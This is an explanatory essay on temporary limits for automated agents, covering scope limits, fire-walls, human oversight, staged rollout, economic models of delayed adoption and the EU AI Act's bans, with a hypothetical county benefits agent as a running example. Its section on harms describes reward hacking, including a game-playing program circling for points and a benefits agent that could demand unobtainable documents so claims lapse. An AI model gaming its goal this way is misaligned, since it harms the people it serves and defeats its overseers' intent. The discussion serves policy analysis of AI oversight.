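# Temporary Limits on Automation: Fire-walls, Human Oversight and Staged Rollout Until the Effects Are Understood

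## The safeguards proposed and where the idea comes from

An automated agent is software or a machine that pursues a goal with little step-by-step human direction. Some researchers and policymakers want to keep such agents within limits until society knows what harm they do. They mainly propose four safeguards: limiting the agent's tasks, putting a barrier between it and other systems, having a person supervise it, and expanding its release in stages. People have had the underlying worry since at least 1960, when the machines they discussed played checkers.

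### One agent and four safeguards

In a hypothetical case, a county benefits office receives 4,000 claims for housing support a month and hands them to an automated agent. The agent reads each application, checks it against payslips and bank records, writes to the claimant for anything missing, decides whether the claimant qualifies and for how much, and orders the payment. It can also reopen old claims and demand money back. The managers have given it the eligibility rules and the goal of clearing the backlog, but have not told it how to reach that goal.

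A scope limit restricts an agent's tasks, settings, resources or degree of independence. The office might let the agent approve claims but not refuse them, cap the payments it can order at $900 a month, and bar it from reopening old cases. It makes sense to treat refusals differently from approvals because a family can lose its home over a wrongful refusal, while a wrongful approval costs the county some money.

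A fire-wall is a technical or institutional separation that stops a failure in one automated system from spreading to others. Suppose the agent misreads a batch of bank records and marks 300 claimants as fraudsters. If the housing database feeds directly into the systems for child support and debt collection, those 300 people may lose several sources of income in one night. With a fire-wall, the marks stay inside the housing office until a clerk sends them on. A fire-wall's permeability is how far events on one side can affect the other. A weekly file that a clerk opens and reads has a lower permeability than a live link, but errors can still get through because a tired clerk may forward everything.

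Human oversight means that a person has both the duty and the power to approve, review, correct or stop what an agent does. A caseworker who must sign every refusal but has only forty seconds for each file has very little power to review or correct those decisions.

In a staged rollout, deployment widens step by step, and each step depends on the results of the one before. The agent would start with 200 claims at one office, where caseworkers would decide the same claims separately, and it would get more only if the comparison went well. Utah's pilot of automated prescription renewals is a real example of starting small. A plan that gradually puts the agent in every office by June, regardless of the results, would not be a staged rollout.

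If the agent miscalculates the income of a claimant whose working hours vary, each safeguard has a different effect. The scope limit prevents the agent from refusing her claim. A fire-wall doesn't prevent a refusal, but it may protect her child support. Oversight protects her if the caseworker actually opens the file. Staged rollout doesn't help her if she is among the first 200 claimants, but it protects those who would have come after her. An office that wanted to protect both her and later claimants would need more than one safeguard.

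### Limits that last until people know more

Unlike a permanent ban, these limits loosen once the office, or whoever regulates it, understands the agent's effects. Someone who thinks no machine should ever decide whether a family gets housing support will not be persuaded by a low error rate, because her objection is not about errors. A supporter of a temporary limit has to be open to changing their mind, and should name in advance the finding that would change it, called an exit criterion. The county's might be that the agent wrongly refuses no more claimants than caseworkers do over twelve months. If nobody has named an exit criterion and nobody is collecting the data, the limit is in practice a permanent ban.

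The limits also differ from safety training, in which developers adjust a model so that it tends to behave well. A scope limit or a fire-wall constrains what the agent can do whatever its tendencies are, so the $900 cap still holds if the training fails. Even flawless training can't teach an agent what nobody knows, so an agent that follows every instruction could still discourage eligible people from applying if no one knew to tell it not to.

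"Understood" could mean that engineers can explain how the agent reached each decision, or that officials know what happens to people as a result. Doctors had a fair idea of what aspirin did to patients for decades before anyone worked out its mechanism. A temporary limit is mostly meant to allow time to learn the consequences, and economists have built models of how long that knowledge is worth waiting for.

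### The harms at issue

The most obvious harm is to the person whose claim the agent decides. When it wrongly refuses her, she cannot pay the rent. Others are harmed too, such as the landlord who goes unpaid or the sister who takes in the children. All of this is external harm, meaning harm to people other than those who decide to use the technology. The claimant is one of those people because the county chose the agent and she had no other office to go to.

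Automation can also damage institutions. Caseworkers who stop deciding claims lose the skill or leave, and after a few years the office could not take the work back. Appeals may get harder too. Berry (2023), in *The Limits of Computation*, quotes Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, who warned in 1972 that when no human is responsible any longer for the machine's output, there is "no basis on which one can challenge" it.

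Slow harms are hard to catch because no single case reveals them. Suppose the agent asks people with irregular hours for one more document than it asks of salaried people. Each request looks reasonable on its own, but three years later fewer casual workers apply, and nobody can say when the decline began. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) describes such harms as systemic and delayed, and points out that even low-stakes decisions can produce them. It cites evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States.

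Why expect more of this from agents than from older software? Chan and colleagues avoided a yes-or-no definition of agency. They named four features that raise it, particularly in combination:

- Underspecification is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without concrete instructions on how.
- Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human in between.
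- Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if its designers had built it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- Long-term planning is the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions that reach far ahead.

The benefits agent scores high on at least the first three. On their account, a factory robot can be highly autonomous without having agency, because it works inside the factory and affects only the product it makes.

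These features help explain how harm arises. Goal-directedness, for instance, can lead to reward hacking, where a system finds an unintended route to a high score. Chan and colleagues cite a program trained to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, which left the track and kept circling to collect points without finishing the race. A benefits agent scored on cleared cases might similarly demand documents that claimants cannot get, so that their claims lapse. If its decisions take effect directly, no colleague is in a position to notice the problem.

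Two of the remedies that Chan and colleagues tentatively suggested are similar to the current proposals. Regulators could set a threshold of agency and keep systems above it out of sectors such as energy, finance, health care and criminal justice. Limits on computing power could slow the growth of agency and leave more time to develop protections. The paper also concedes that small studies and simulations will almost certainly miss some of what happens at full scale. This complicates any temporary limit, because a trial that finds no harm does not show that a system is safe.

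### Older versions of the argument

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, started from checkers programs that could beat their own programmer after ten to twenty hours of play and training. He argued that a machine can escape people's control by being faster than they are, even if it is no cleverer. People may in principle be able to criticise what the machine does, but their criticism may come long after it could have helped.

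Wiener also thought an off switch was not enough, because an operator without timely information does not know when to press it. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he gets no signal of where his limbs are. In another example, a bottle factory runs at maximum output and bankrupts its owner with unsold stock before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. The benefits office could also learn of its mistakes too late if the agent decides 4,000 claims in an afternoon and the appeals arrive in the spring. Wiener argued that understanding of machines should develop in step with their performance. This is very close to the condition proposed today, although he suggested no rule to bring it about and nobody to enforce one.

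Weizenbaum was concerned with whether computers were fit for a task, rather than with speed. He argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that since nobody had a way to make computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom" (quoted in Berry, *Judging Computation*, 2024). The word "now" makes this limit sound provisional, but the preceding lines suggest a lasting objection. He wrote there that computers might reach correct judicial or psychiatric decisions, but always on grounds that no human being should accept.

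In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) replied to a harsh review of his book by McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research. By Weizenbaum's account, McCarthy could see no good objection to machine psychotherapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum feared that it would lead patients to regard themselves as mere objects, and he doubted that such a result could be called a "cure". A trial showing that symptoms improved would not have answered this objection, so his position on machine psychotherapy was closer to a permanent ban than to a temporary limit.

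Another argument in Weizenbaum's book comes much closer to a temporary limit. According to Buchanan's *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum would also renounce projects with irreversible side effects that people cannot entirely foresee. Irreversibility here means that a technology is hard to withdraw once people and institutions depend on it. Rough Type's *Eliza's world* quotes Weizenbaum's explanation that a computer can become so enmeshed in a structure that nobody can remove it without fatally impairing the whole, so introducing one "may constitute an irreversible commitment".

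David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the problem its standard form in 1980, which Genus and Stirling (2018) quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Early in a technology's life, people can still control it but know too little about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a later article in the UCLA Law Review, attributes this loss of control to groups that have grown up around the technology and have an interest in keeping it. In the county, these might be the vendor, the managers who cut the payroll, and the many claimants who now get an answer the same day.

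A temporary limit is meant to get round the dilemma by holding a technology at the stage where people can still change it while they learn about its effects. If some harms appear only in mass use, people won't learn about them while the limit lasts. Collingridge's other remedies include keeping several technical options open, making systems less sensitive to error, and preferring many small units to a few very large ones. Genus and Stirling think the many writers who cite him neglect these remedies. For the benefits office, following them would mean keeping some caseworkers on claims even after the agent had proved reliable.

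The language for acting before the evidence is complete comes from environmental policy's precautionary principle, which has weak and strong forms. Governments adopted a weak form in Principle 15 of the UN Conference on Environment and Development's *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under Principle 15, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. They can still choose which measures to take.

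The UN General Assembly's *World Charter for Nature* (1982) is ten years older and much stricter. It requires anyone proposing an activity likely to pose a significant risk to nature to show that the expected benefits outweigh the potential damage. Where the potential adverse effects are "not fully understood, the activities should not proceed". The *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), from a meeting in Racine, Wisconsin, likewise places the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity rather than the public.

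These texts address the environment and human health, so they apply to a benefits office only by analogy, but the difference between them is still relevant there. Under the Rio standard, the county could not postpone an inexpensive cap on the agent's powers merely because nobody had yet proved that the agent makes mistakes, while under the Charter's standard it could not switch the agent on at all. "Until its effects are understood" echoes the Charter and is too strict if taken literally, because nobody fully understands the effects of human caseworkers either, and delay harms families stuck in the backlog for months. Staged rollout falls somewhere between the two standards, since the agent may run on a small scale but its sponsor must justify each extension.

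### How far agents act on their own in late 2026

In 2023 Chan and colleagues wrote that systems able to make open-ended decisions over long periods without human intervention had not yet reached widespread public use. By December 2026 Meta and OpenAI were both offering personal agents to ordinary consumers. Meta launched Muse in September. *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails* (Revell, 2026) reports the company's statement that Muse can send emails, book travel, sell a car and make payments autonomously. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) adds that it can fill out forms and negotiate for its user, that Meta first opened it only to adults in the United States, and that it runs on a dedicated virtual machine (a simulated computer separate from others), which is a kind of fire-wall. OpenAI released its agents, Dots,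 the same month. According to the company's description in CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*, they can schedule meetings, make travel arrangements and debug computer systems. On December 2 OpenAI extended them to its Plus subscribers worldwide. Its announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, gives the example of a dot that spots a price cut and starts a refund request once the user approves. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that purchases through OpenAI's Wallet feature also need the user's approval. Such announcements show who can use an agent, but they are a poor guide to how often agents act unchecked. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz that Dots had begun with a small group partly because they need so much computing power and partly so that the company and its users could learn how people use them. When OpenAI widened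 access in December, it credited improvements in efficiency, which have no bearing on whether the agents do harm.

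## The argument for holding automation back until its harms are known

Someone who wants to hold automated agents back for a while does not have to prove that they are dangerous. It is enough that nobody knows yet and that finding out is worth the wait. The argument has four premises:

1. The harms of automation are uncertain and may be large.
2. Society cannot undo some kinds of adoption.
3. Delay or limited use brings knowledge of the harms.
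4. The people who decide to adopt do not bear all of the harm.

If all four are true, society should keep adoption small at first and let it grow as the evidence comes in.

The county benefits office shows why the argument depends on each of them. If the managers already knew that the agent wrongly refuses one claimant in fifty, they could decide whether that was acceptable. If they could bring back the caseworkers on the day trouble appeared, they would risk little by trying the agent now. If they learned nothing from a year of waiting, they would face the same choice again with a longer backlog. And if they would lose their own homes when the agent wrongly refused a claimant, they would wait without being required to.

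The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, made a similar case in a March 2023 open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. At the time, economists had barely examined whether slowing a promising technology ever makes sense. Several have since modeled the question, and they disagree mainly about how people learn of the harms.

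### A model in which waiting pays

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) describes an economy with many sectors, each of which uses an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at the start whether the new technology will turn out to have many harmful uses, an event the paper calls a disaster. If a disaster happens, every sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to the technology's power, and some of those sectors cannot switch back.

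The longer we go without a disaster, the less likely it is that one is coming. Let μ be the probability that a disaster is coming, and λ the yearly rate at which it would strike if it were. Without a disaster, μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ) a year. If μ starts at 20% and the average wait for a coming disaster is 20 years (λ = 0.05), μ falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and about 3% after 40.

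In the simple case where the new technology suits every sector equally well, a sector should switch once

N − O > μ × λ × η × [O ÷ (ρ − g) + (δ − 1) × N ÷ (ρ − G)]

N and O are what the sector would produce this year with the new and the old technology, and G and g are the rates at which those amounts grow. Society discounts future output at the rate ρ. η is the chance that a sector cannot switch back, and δ is the yearly damage after a disaster as a multiple of N. The left side is the extra output from switching now. The right side is the chance that a disaster strikes now and traps the sector, multiplied by what society would then lose, which is the output of the old technology plus any damage beyond what the new one produces.

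Acemoglu and Lensman tested the rule with a discount rate of 4%, growth of 2% for the old technology and 2.6% for the new, and a 50% chance that a sector cannot switch back. Damages ranged from one to five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the new technology would produce about 13% more than the old. A sector with damages equal to its output should then switch, because its expected loss is about 11% of the old output, which is less than the gain. A sector with damages of three times its output should wait, because its expected loss is about 44%.

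On these figures, full adoption takes about 40 years. The formula gives no adoption for roughly the first 18 years, and about half the sectors have still not adopted the technology in year 35. The estimated probability of a disaster has to become quite small before adoption is worth the risk in the most dangerous sectors.

If the new technology grows at 3.8% instead, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why faster growth slows adoption. The damage grows with the technology's power, so a fast-growing technology does more harm if it goes wrong. Fast growth also puts most of the benefit in the far future, so a few years' delay at the start takes away little of the total. The first sectors switch sooner, at around year 9, because the new technology pulls ahead of the old one faster, but the dangerous sectors have to wait longer. When the damage is smaller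 than the sector's own output, faster growth speeds up adoption.

The 40-year figure depends on uncertain inputs and is not a forecast. The 20% comes from doubling the median answer in a survey that asked AI experts about existential risk, which is a weak basis for a number about disinformation or cyberattacks. The assumed damage is also severe, since even in the safest sector a disaster would cancel out everything the new technology produces. Acemoglu and Lensman call the work a first attempt and say there is huge uncertainty about the values. Their finding that a rollout should be gradual and start where the damage would be smallest is more durable. They also found that a chance of very large damage lengthens the best delay even when the expected damage is small.

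### Adoption that people cannot undo

If η is zero, the right side of the formula is also zero, and every sector should switch as soon as the new technology is better. The case for waiting in this model therefore depends entirely on irreversibility. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of ChatGPT in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even after it becomes clear that it harms learning. They assume irreversibility without explaining what causes it.

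One explanation is that people lose the ability to do the work. In the model from *The AI Skill Trap*, AI is too cheap from society's point of view, so some workers rely on it more than they should. After several periods of heavy use, their skills have decayed so far that relearning would cost more than they could earn back in the rest of their careers. Workers who start above a certain skill level, which varies from person to person, keep investing in their skills. The model covers the loss of skills, and economists have other models for the loss of jobs.

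With a mechanism like this, irreversibility builds up over time. The county could hand claims back to its caseworkers two months after switching on the agent, but probably not three years after. A fixed 50% estimate of the chance of being stuck is therefore too high for the second month and perhaps too low for the third year. So irreversibility is a much better argument against wide and long use than against a small trial.

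The county could also reduce its chance of being stuck by keeping a fifth of the claims with caseworkers and writing an exit clause into the vendor's contract. If such precautions cut that chance from 50% to 10%, then in the example above, the expected loss in year 20 for the sector with damages of three times its output would fall from 44% to about 9%. That is less than the 13% gain, so the sector could switch then instead of waiting until about year 35. Keeping a way back may therefore be worth more than many years of caution, and anyone who proposes a long limit should explain why nobody can provide one.

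### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

Acemoglu and Lensman assume "learning by waiting", meaning that society learns about a technology's harms at the same speed however many sectors use it. They argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. The alternative is "learning by doing", where people discover harms only through real use.

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, modeled how the best rate of AI adoption depends on the way its harms are discovered. The model, in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans 2024), has two periods. A planner chooses how widely to use AI in the first period, may learn that it is harmful, and then chooses again in the second. Under learning by doing, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of use, so 30% adoption gives a 30% chance.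 Under what Gans calls lab learning, the chance is the same however widely AI is used.

Suppose full use brings a benefit of 1 per period, with a 20% chance that it also does damage of 4. On average, full use in one period is worth 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so the planner mildly favours it. The second period counts for 90% as much as the first. Gans's payoff functions give the following results.

| Can the planner undo adoption? | How harm comes to light | Best use in the first period | Expected value |
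|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Through use | 100% | 0.92 |
| No | Through use | 69% | 0.43 |
| No | With time, 50% chance of detection | 0% | 0.45 |
| No | Never | 100% | 0.38 |

When the planner can undo adoption, full use at once shows for certain whether automation is harmful. The planner gets 0.2 in the first period, and then has an 80% chance of a benefit of 1 if automation proves harmless, which is worth 0.72 after discounting. The total is 0.92, compared with 0.18 for holding back entirely in the first period.

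When a planner cannot undo the adoption of automation and its harm shows only through use, wider use makes the harm more likely to come to light but leaves less of the economy to protect. The value of using automation in a share x of the economy is 0.18 + 0.2x + 0.54x(1 − x), which peaks at 69%.

If harm becomes known over time, holding back entirely is best. With a 50% chance of detection, the planner calls off a harmful rollout half the time, before committing to anything. Waiting is worth 0.45, compared with 0.38 for full use at once.

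The most important case for the argument is the last row of the table, where the planner cannot undo adoption and will never learn anything. Full use at once is again best. So irreversibility does not justify delay when the expected benefit is positive and the planner would learn nothing by waiting. In this example, a period of waiting is worthwhile only if it has at least a 37% chance of exposing the harm. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, applies this to the pause proposals, concluding that anyone who cannot learn about the harms during a pause has no option but to push forward, "unless you are really worried".

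Learning by doing can even justify use by a pessimist. If the chance of harm is 26%, full use loses a little on average, and a planner with nothing to learn would never adopt. But when harm shows through use, the best first step is to adopt at 47%, even though there is no way back, because the trial may show that the technology is safe. When the planner can undo adoption, it is worth trying the technology at full scale up to a 39% chance of harm. (Gans's January 2024 draft has two apparent misprints here. One puts this limit at 61% and the other puts the 69% in the table at 94%, but neither follows from the draft's own payoffs.)

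Gans grants that testing before release works for medicines and building codes, where the product behaves much the same in the trial as in ordinary use. It works less well when people change their behaviour in response to the product. A social media algorithm may seem harmless in a short test and still change how people behave once everyone uses it. Generative AI's effects in schools are hard to study in advance because the technology may discourage students by making assessment harder, but over the longer term it also gives them new ways to learn.

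The county would face both kinds of harm. If its agent wrongly refuses one eligible claimant in ten, a trial with 200 claims would almost certainly reveal the error, even though 200 claims is only 5% of a month's work. Gans's assumption that 5% use gives a 5% chance of discovery is far too pessimistic for such an error. But it may be too optimistic for the harm that appears when casual workers across the county hear that applying is hopeless, because 200 claims may be too few to start the rumour.

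A single county can also learn while it waits by watching a neighboring county that automates first. A whole society cannot learn this way if every county follows the same cautious rule, because no county will have automated for the others to watch.

Despite the disagreement over theory, the practical proposals are fairly similar. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that people may learn from early use, which could justify experiments in a few sectors. Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, also expects harms that are difficult to reverse, but recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause. Both positions are compatible with a staged rollout, although Gans's model often implies much larger early stages.

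### Why adopters would not wait on their own

A delay has to be imposed only if firms would not wait long enough on their own. A firm that would suffer all the damage from a disaster would follow the same adoption rule as society. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each firm follows the rule above but counts only the damage it would suffer itself, so firms adopt too early. They may also adopt in the wrong order, because the sectors that would most harm the public are not always those that would most harm their owners. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy and profitable for the platforms.

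A tax on use could correct this if regulators set a separate rate for each sector, but they would need to know much about the damage in each. A single rate would slow adoption in every sector without changing the order in which sectors adopt. Acemoglu and Lensman's alternative is to let low-damage sectors choose freely and bar high-damage sectors from the technology until a set date. They call this temporary limit on scope a regulatory sandbox, although the term usually means a supervised trial with relaxed rules.

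They proved that some version of this policy always beats having no regulation, provided that firms ignore part of the damage in every sector and that sectors differ only in how much damage they would do. Suppose the regulator lifts the ban when society would want the least dangerous barred sector to start using the technology. Until then, use in any barred sector would do more harm than good, so society loses nothing by banning it. After that, firms do what they would have done without the ban.

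The proof shows only that a good threshold and a good end date exist. A regulator who picks the wrong sectors or too late a date can easily make things worse than if it had not intervened. The regulator also has to know roughly which sectors are the most dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman think that is a reasonable assumption and point to the European Union's AI Act, which already treats some uses as high-risk. Their proof doesn't cover a ban that lasts until someone feels confident, because such a ban may never end.

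Regulators could instead leave the timing to developers and make them test their products, seek approval or pay for the damage. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles compared these options in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In their model, a developer chooses how novel an algorithm to build, and more novelty means more uncertainty about the harm to others. The developer bears the harm only as one household among many. If a thousand households are affected, the developer will release an algorithm about a thousand times more harmful than society would accept.

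Approval stops bad releases but does not correct the choice of what to build. A developer who cares too little about harm still aims for designs that are too risky and hopes they are approved. Mandatory testing alone prevents neither bad releases nor risky designs, since a developer can learn that a product is harmful and sell it anyway. Full liability, where the developer pays for all the harm, would solve both problems in this model. But real companies can go bankrupt, and once liability is capped at the developer's revenue, an early release to everyone becomes too attractive again.

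Testing combined with limited liability comes close to the best outcome. The developer cannot skip the test, and after it the threat of losing all revenue is enough to keep harmful products off the market. The remaining drawback is the delay for products that were safe enough to release immediately, which is small if the test is short. The result depends on the generous assumption that a test on a tiny group reveals the harm perfectly.

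Three years later, the same economists reached a different conclusion in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles 2026). They suppose that developers are more optimistic than society and that regulators cannot see developers' true beliefs. Liability then works badly, because a developer who is sure that nothing will go wrong expects to pay nothing. A tax on expected harm fails too, because it would have to be higher for optimists, and developers would therefore pretend to be worried. In this model, the best policy when uncertainty is high is to require a trial with a limited number of users, then approve or withdraw the product based on the results.

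Approval was inadequate in the earlier model because the developer chose how risky a design to build. The developer does not make that choice in the main version of the new model, so the two results do not conflict. In both models the regulator requires a trial when uncertainty is high. Whether to add approval or liability to the trial depends on the main problem. Approval works better if developers sincerely underestimate the danger, but if they know the danger and build risky products anyway, liability is needed to make them pay for the harm.

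The newer model treats testing more realistically, since learning about a product may require many users and still leave some uncertainty. But Guerreiro and colleagues judge every outcome by society's beliefs. If the developers are right to be optimistic and the regulator is too nervous, the policy that is best by this standard holds back good products. They also find no role for a trial when the regulator cannot reverse a release. In that case, they conclude, the regulator should allow products whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms and forbid the rest.

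Some developers hold back without being ordered to. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as a limited rollout meant to reveal risks before wider use. In their model, a developer also runs trials voluntarily when the uncertainty is high enough, but less often and with more users than would be best for society.

### Speed limits for a technology that firms understand better

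Regulators usually have to make rules for a technology they understand less well than the firm that builds it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models this problem. In the model, a firm can scale its technology up over time but never down. Some harms are revealed by scaling (learning by doing) and others by the passage of time (learning by waiting), and a side effect may appear only after the technology has been used at a large scale for long enough.

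Their policy is an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator caps how far the firm may have scaled, based on what the regulator has learned by then. The firm may not exceed the cap, but below it the firm pays nothing and can do as it likes. For the county, this could mean a cap of 200 claims in January and 600 in April, with a different April cap if the January audit found something bad.

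The regulator finds the right cap by working out how it would scale the technology itself, given only its own information. Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem is that this cap gives the best worst-case guarantee. Whatever the firm knows, and however little it cares about the harm to others, society does at least as well on average as if the regulator had been in charge. No other rule can guarantee more, because the firm may know nothing that the regulator doesn't.

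The guarantee holds because the firm can depart from the regulator's plan only by going more slowly. In the model, the firm is always at least as keen to take risks as society is. So if it slows down, it has learned something worrying or expects that it might, and society benefits from its caution.

The second theorem concerns whether the regulator will stick to the rule. A firm that expects the regulator to give way later may act now to make that more likely. Koh and Sanguanmoo proved that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that gives the best guarantee and never leaves the regulator wanting to replace it partway through. A rule that also taxed the firm below the cap would not meet both conditions.

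These results depend on some strong assumptions:

- The technology is either good or bad, and more of it makes the good case better and the bad case worse.
- The firm knows at least as much as the regulator.
- The firm is never more cautious than society.
- The regulator can see how far the firm has scaled and can enforce the cap.

The assumption about caution is easiest to doubt for public bodies. A county that fears lawsuits might leave a useful agent switched off for years, and a speed limit wouldn't change that. The theorems also don't give an actual speed. In Gans's example, the best first step was 69% when harm was revealed by use and zero when it was revealed by the passage of time, and a regulator would have to decide which case applied. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to monitor them.

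They do add a reason for delay that Gans's objection doesn't address. Slow scaling also gives people time to reduce the harm, for instance through safety research or new laws. Both theorems still hold if a bad technology can become good over time and does so less readily at larger scales. A pause could therefore be worthwhile even if nobody learned anything from it, as long as people used it to prepare. The county could spend three months hiring appeals staff, and wrongful refusals would do less damage afterwards even if nobody had learned how common they were.

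Koh and Sanguanmoo consider the 2023 pause letter premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and scaling them has taught people a great deal. The point about learning is fair, but the lack of significant harm so far is weaker evidence than it sounds, at least if a disaster would be slow to appear. On Acemoglu and Lensman's figures, three years without harm lower the estimated probability of a disaster only from 20% to about 18%.

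### The harm that delay does

Critics of precaution object that its supporters consider the risks of acting but not the risks of holding back. In the best-known version of this objection, *Laws of Fear* (2005), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that the strong precautionary principle gives no guidance. Regulation and inaction both carry risks, so the principle forbids every option. Strict testing of new medicines, for example, protects patients from bad drugs but also keeps good drugs from patients who need them. In the county, the strict standard of the World Charter for Nature would rule out leaving the backlog in place as well as using the agent.

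Gans similarly objects that studies already show AI raises productivity, particularly among less skilled and less experienced workers, while many of its harms are still guesses. The mere prospect of regulation may also discourage useful work. Gans cites Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability.

Sunstein's objection is right about the strong principle, and a supporter of temporary limits should give that principle up. The objection weakens the argument in this section much less, because this argument doesn't assume that the status quo is safe. The left side of Acemoglu and Lensman's rule includes the extra output that a sector gives up each year by not switching. If that loss is large enough, then under the rule the sector should switch now.

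Supporters can add that automating too early is harder to correct than waiting too long. A county that has waited can switch the agent on the next day, but one that has lost its caseworkers can't get them back so quickly. That is a good reason to lean towards waiting when the expected harms are otherwise similar.

The argument for delaying automation works only if the delay itself does no permanent harm. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, waiting reduces output somewhat, but the new technology improves at the same pace whether or not anyone uses it. If the technology improves mainly through use, delay reduces output by more than their figures suggest. Delay can also do irreversible harm, as when a family is evicted while its claim sits in a queue or a patient dies before a treatment arrives. In such cases, supporters have to compare the irreversible harm of delay with that of automation.

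Suppose the agent would save 20 families a month from losing their homes by clearing the backlog. There is a one in ten chance that it has a hidden fault, which would cause another 100 families a month to lose their homes, and with full use the office would need a year to notice and remove it. Switching the agent on everywhere today would save an average of 120 homes over the year. A three-month trial on 5% of claims would save about 164 if it reliably exposed the fault. If the trial took six months, it would save only 111, fewer than with no trial.

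## Limits on what automated agents may do

A county that starts its agent on 5% of claims limits how many people the agent can affect. It also needs scope limits, which restrict what the agent may do to them.

### Four kinds of scope limit

A limit by task forbids the agent from doing something, such as refusing a claim. A limit by setting allows a task in one place and forbids it in another. The county might let the agent handle ordinary housing claims but not claims by people in a domestic violence shelter, because a letter sent to the wrong address could get someone killed.

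A limit on permissions and resources restricts the money, data and tools an agent can access. The county's agent might be allowed to read three months of bank records and order payments of up to $900 a month for each claimant, but have no password for the debt-collection system. A limit on independence sets how much the agent may do before a person has to step in. The agent might be allowed to send one request for documents on its own but need a caseworker's approval for a second.

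These limits fail in different ways. A limit by task is open to interpretation, so a vendor could argue that asking for a sixth document isn't a refusal. A limit on permissions needs less interpretation, because an agent without the password can't open the debt-collection system, whatever its purpose. A limit on independence depends on how well the caseworker intervenes. Lawmakers have relied mainly on limits by task and setting.

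### Uses that the European Union forbids

The best-known limits are in the European Union's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, part of its AI Act. They apply to AI systems in general, including agents. Article 5 bans:

- manipulating or deceiving people into decisions that are likely to cause significant harm
- exploiting a person's age, disability or social or economic situation in the same way
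- social scoring, where a rating of someone's behaviour or personality leads to bad treatment that is out of proportion or in an unrelated context
- predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits
- building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or security cameras
- inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
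- using biometric data to infer such things as a person's race, politics or sexual orientation
- live biometric identification by police in public places, with narrow exceptions such as the search for a kidnapped person

Article 5 contains all four kinds of limit. The ban on social scoring restricts a task, and the ban on inferring emotions restricts a setting, since it applies only in workplaces and education. The ban on scraping faces restricts data. Where police may use live identification, the limit is on independence. They normally need permission beforehand from a judge or an independent authority, and nobody may make a decision that harms a person's legal position based on the match alone. Most of the bans apply to both the companies that sell a system and anyone who uses it.

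The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added bans on systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent or that make child sexual abuse material. The bans are due to take effect on December 2, 2026, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (2026).

None of the bans has an end date. The Commission must consider every year whether the list needs changing, but only new legislation can change it. In the first review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the European Commission looked for harmful practices that neither the list nor other EU law covered. The review therefore had a test for adding bans but none for lifting them. The Commission regards the banned practices as violations of fundamental rights by their nature, so learning more about their effects would not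 make them acceptable. Like Weizenbaum's objection to machine psychotherapy, Article 5 is closer to a permanent ban than to a temporary limit.

By contrast, the Act allows "high-risk" uses under conditions, including the human oversight that Article 14 requires. The rule for these uses is much closer to an exit criterion, since the Commission can take a use off the high-risk list if it shows that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removing it would not reduce overall protection.

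Nobody knows yet how well companies obey Article 5. The original bans applied from February 2025, but the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* announced that enforcement began only on August 2, 2026. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that in March 2026, seven months after the deadline for naming national contact points, the Commission's list of them covered only eight of the 27 member states. Governments told the Commission that they had too little practical experience to judge whether the bans worked. A company that violates a ban can now be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026).

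### Decisions that US states reserve for licensed people

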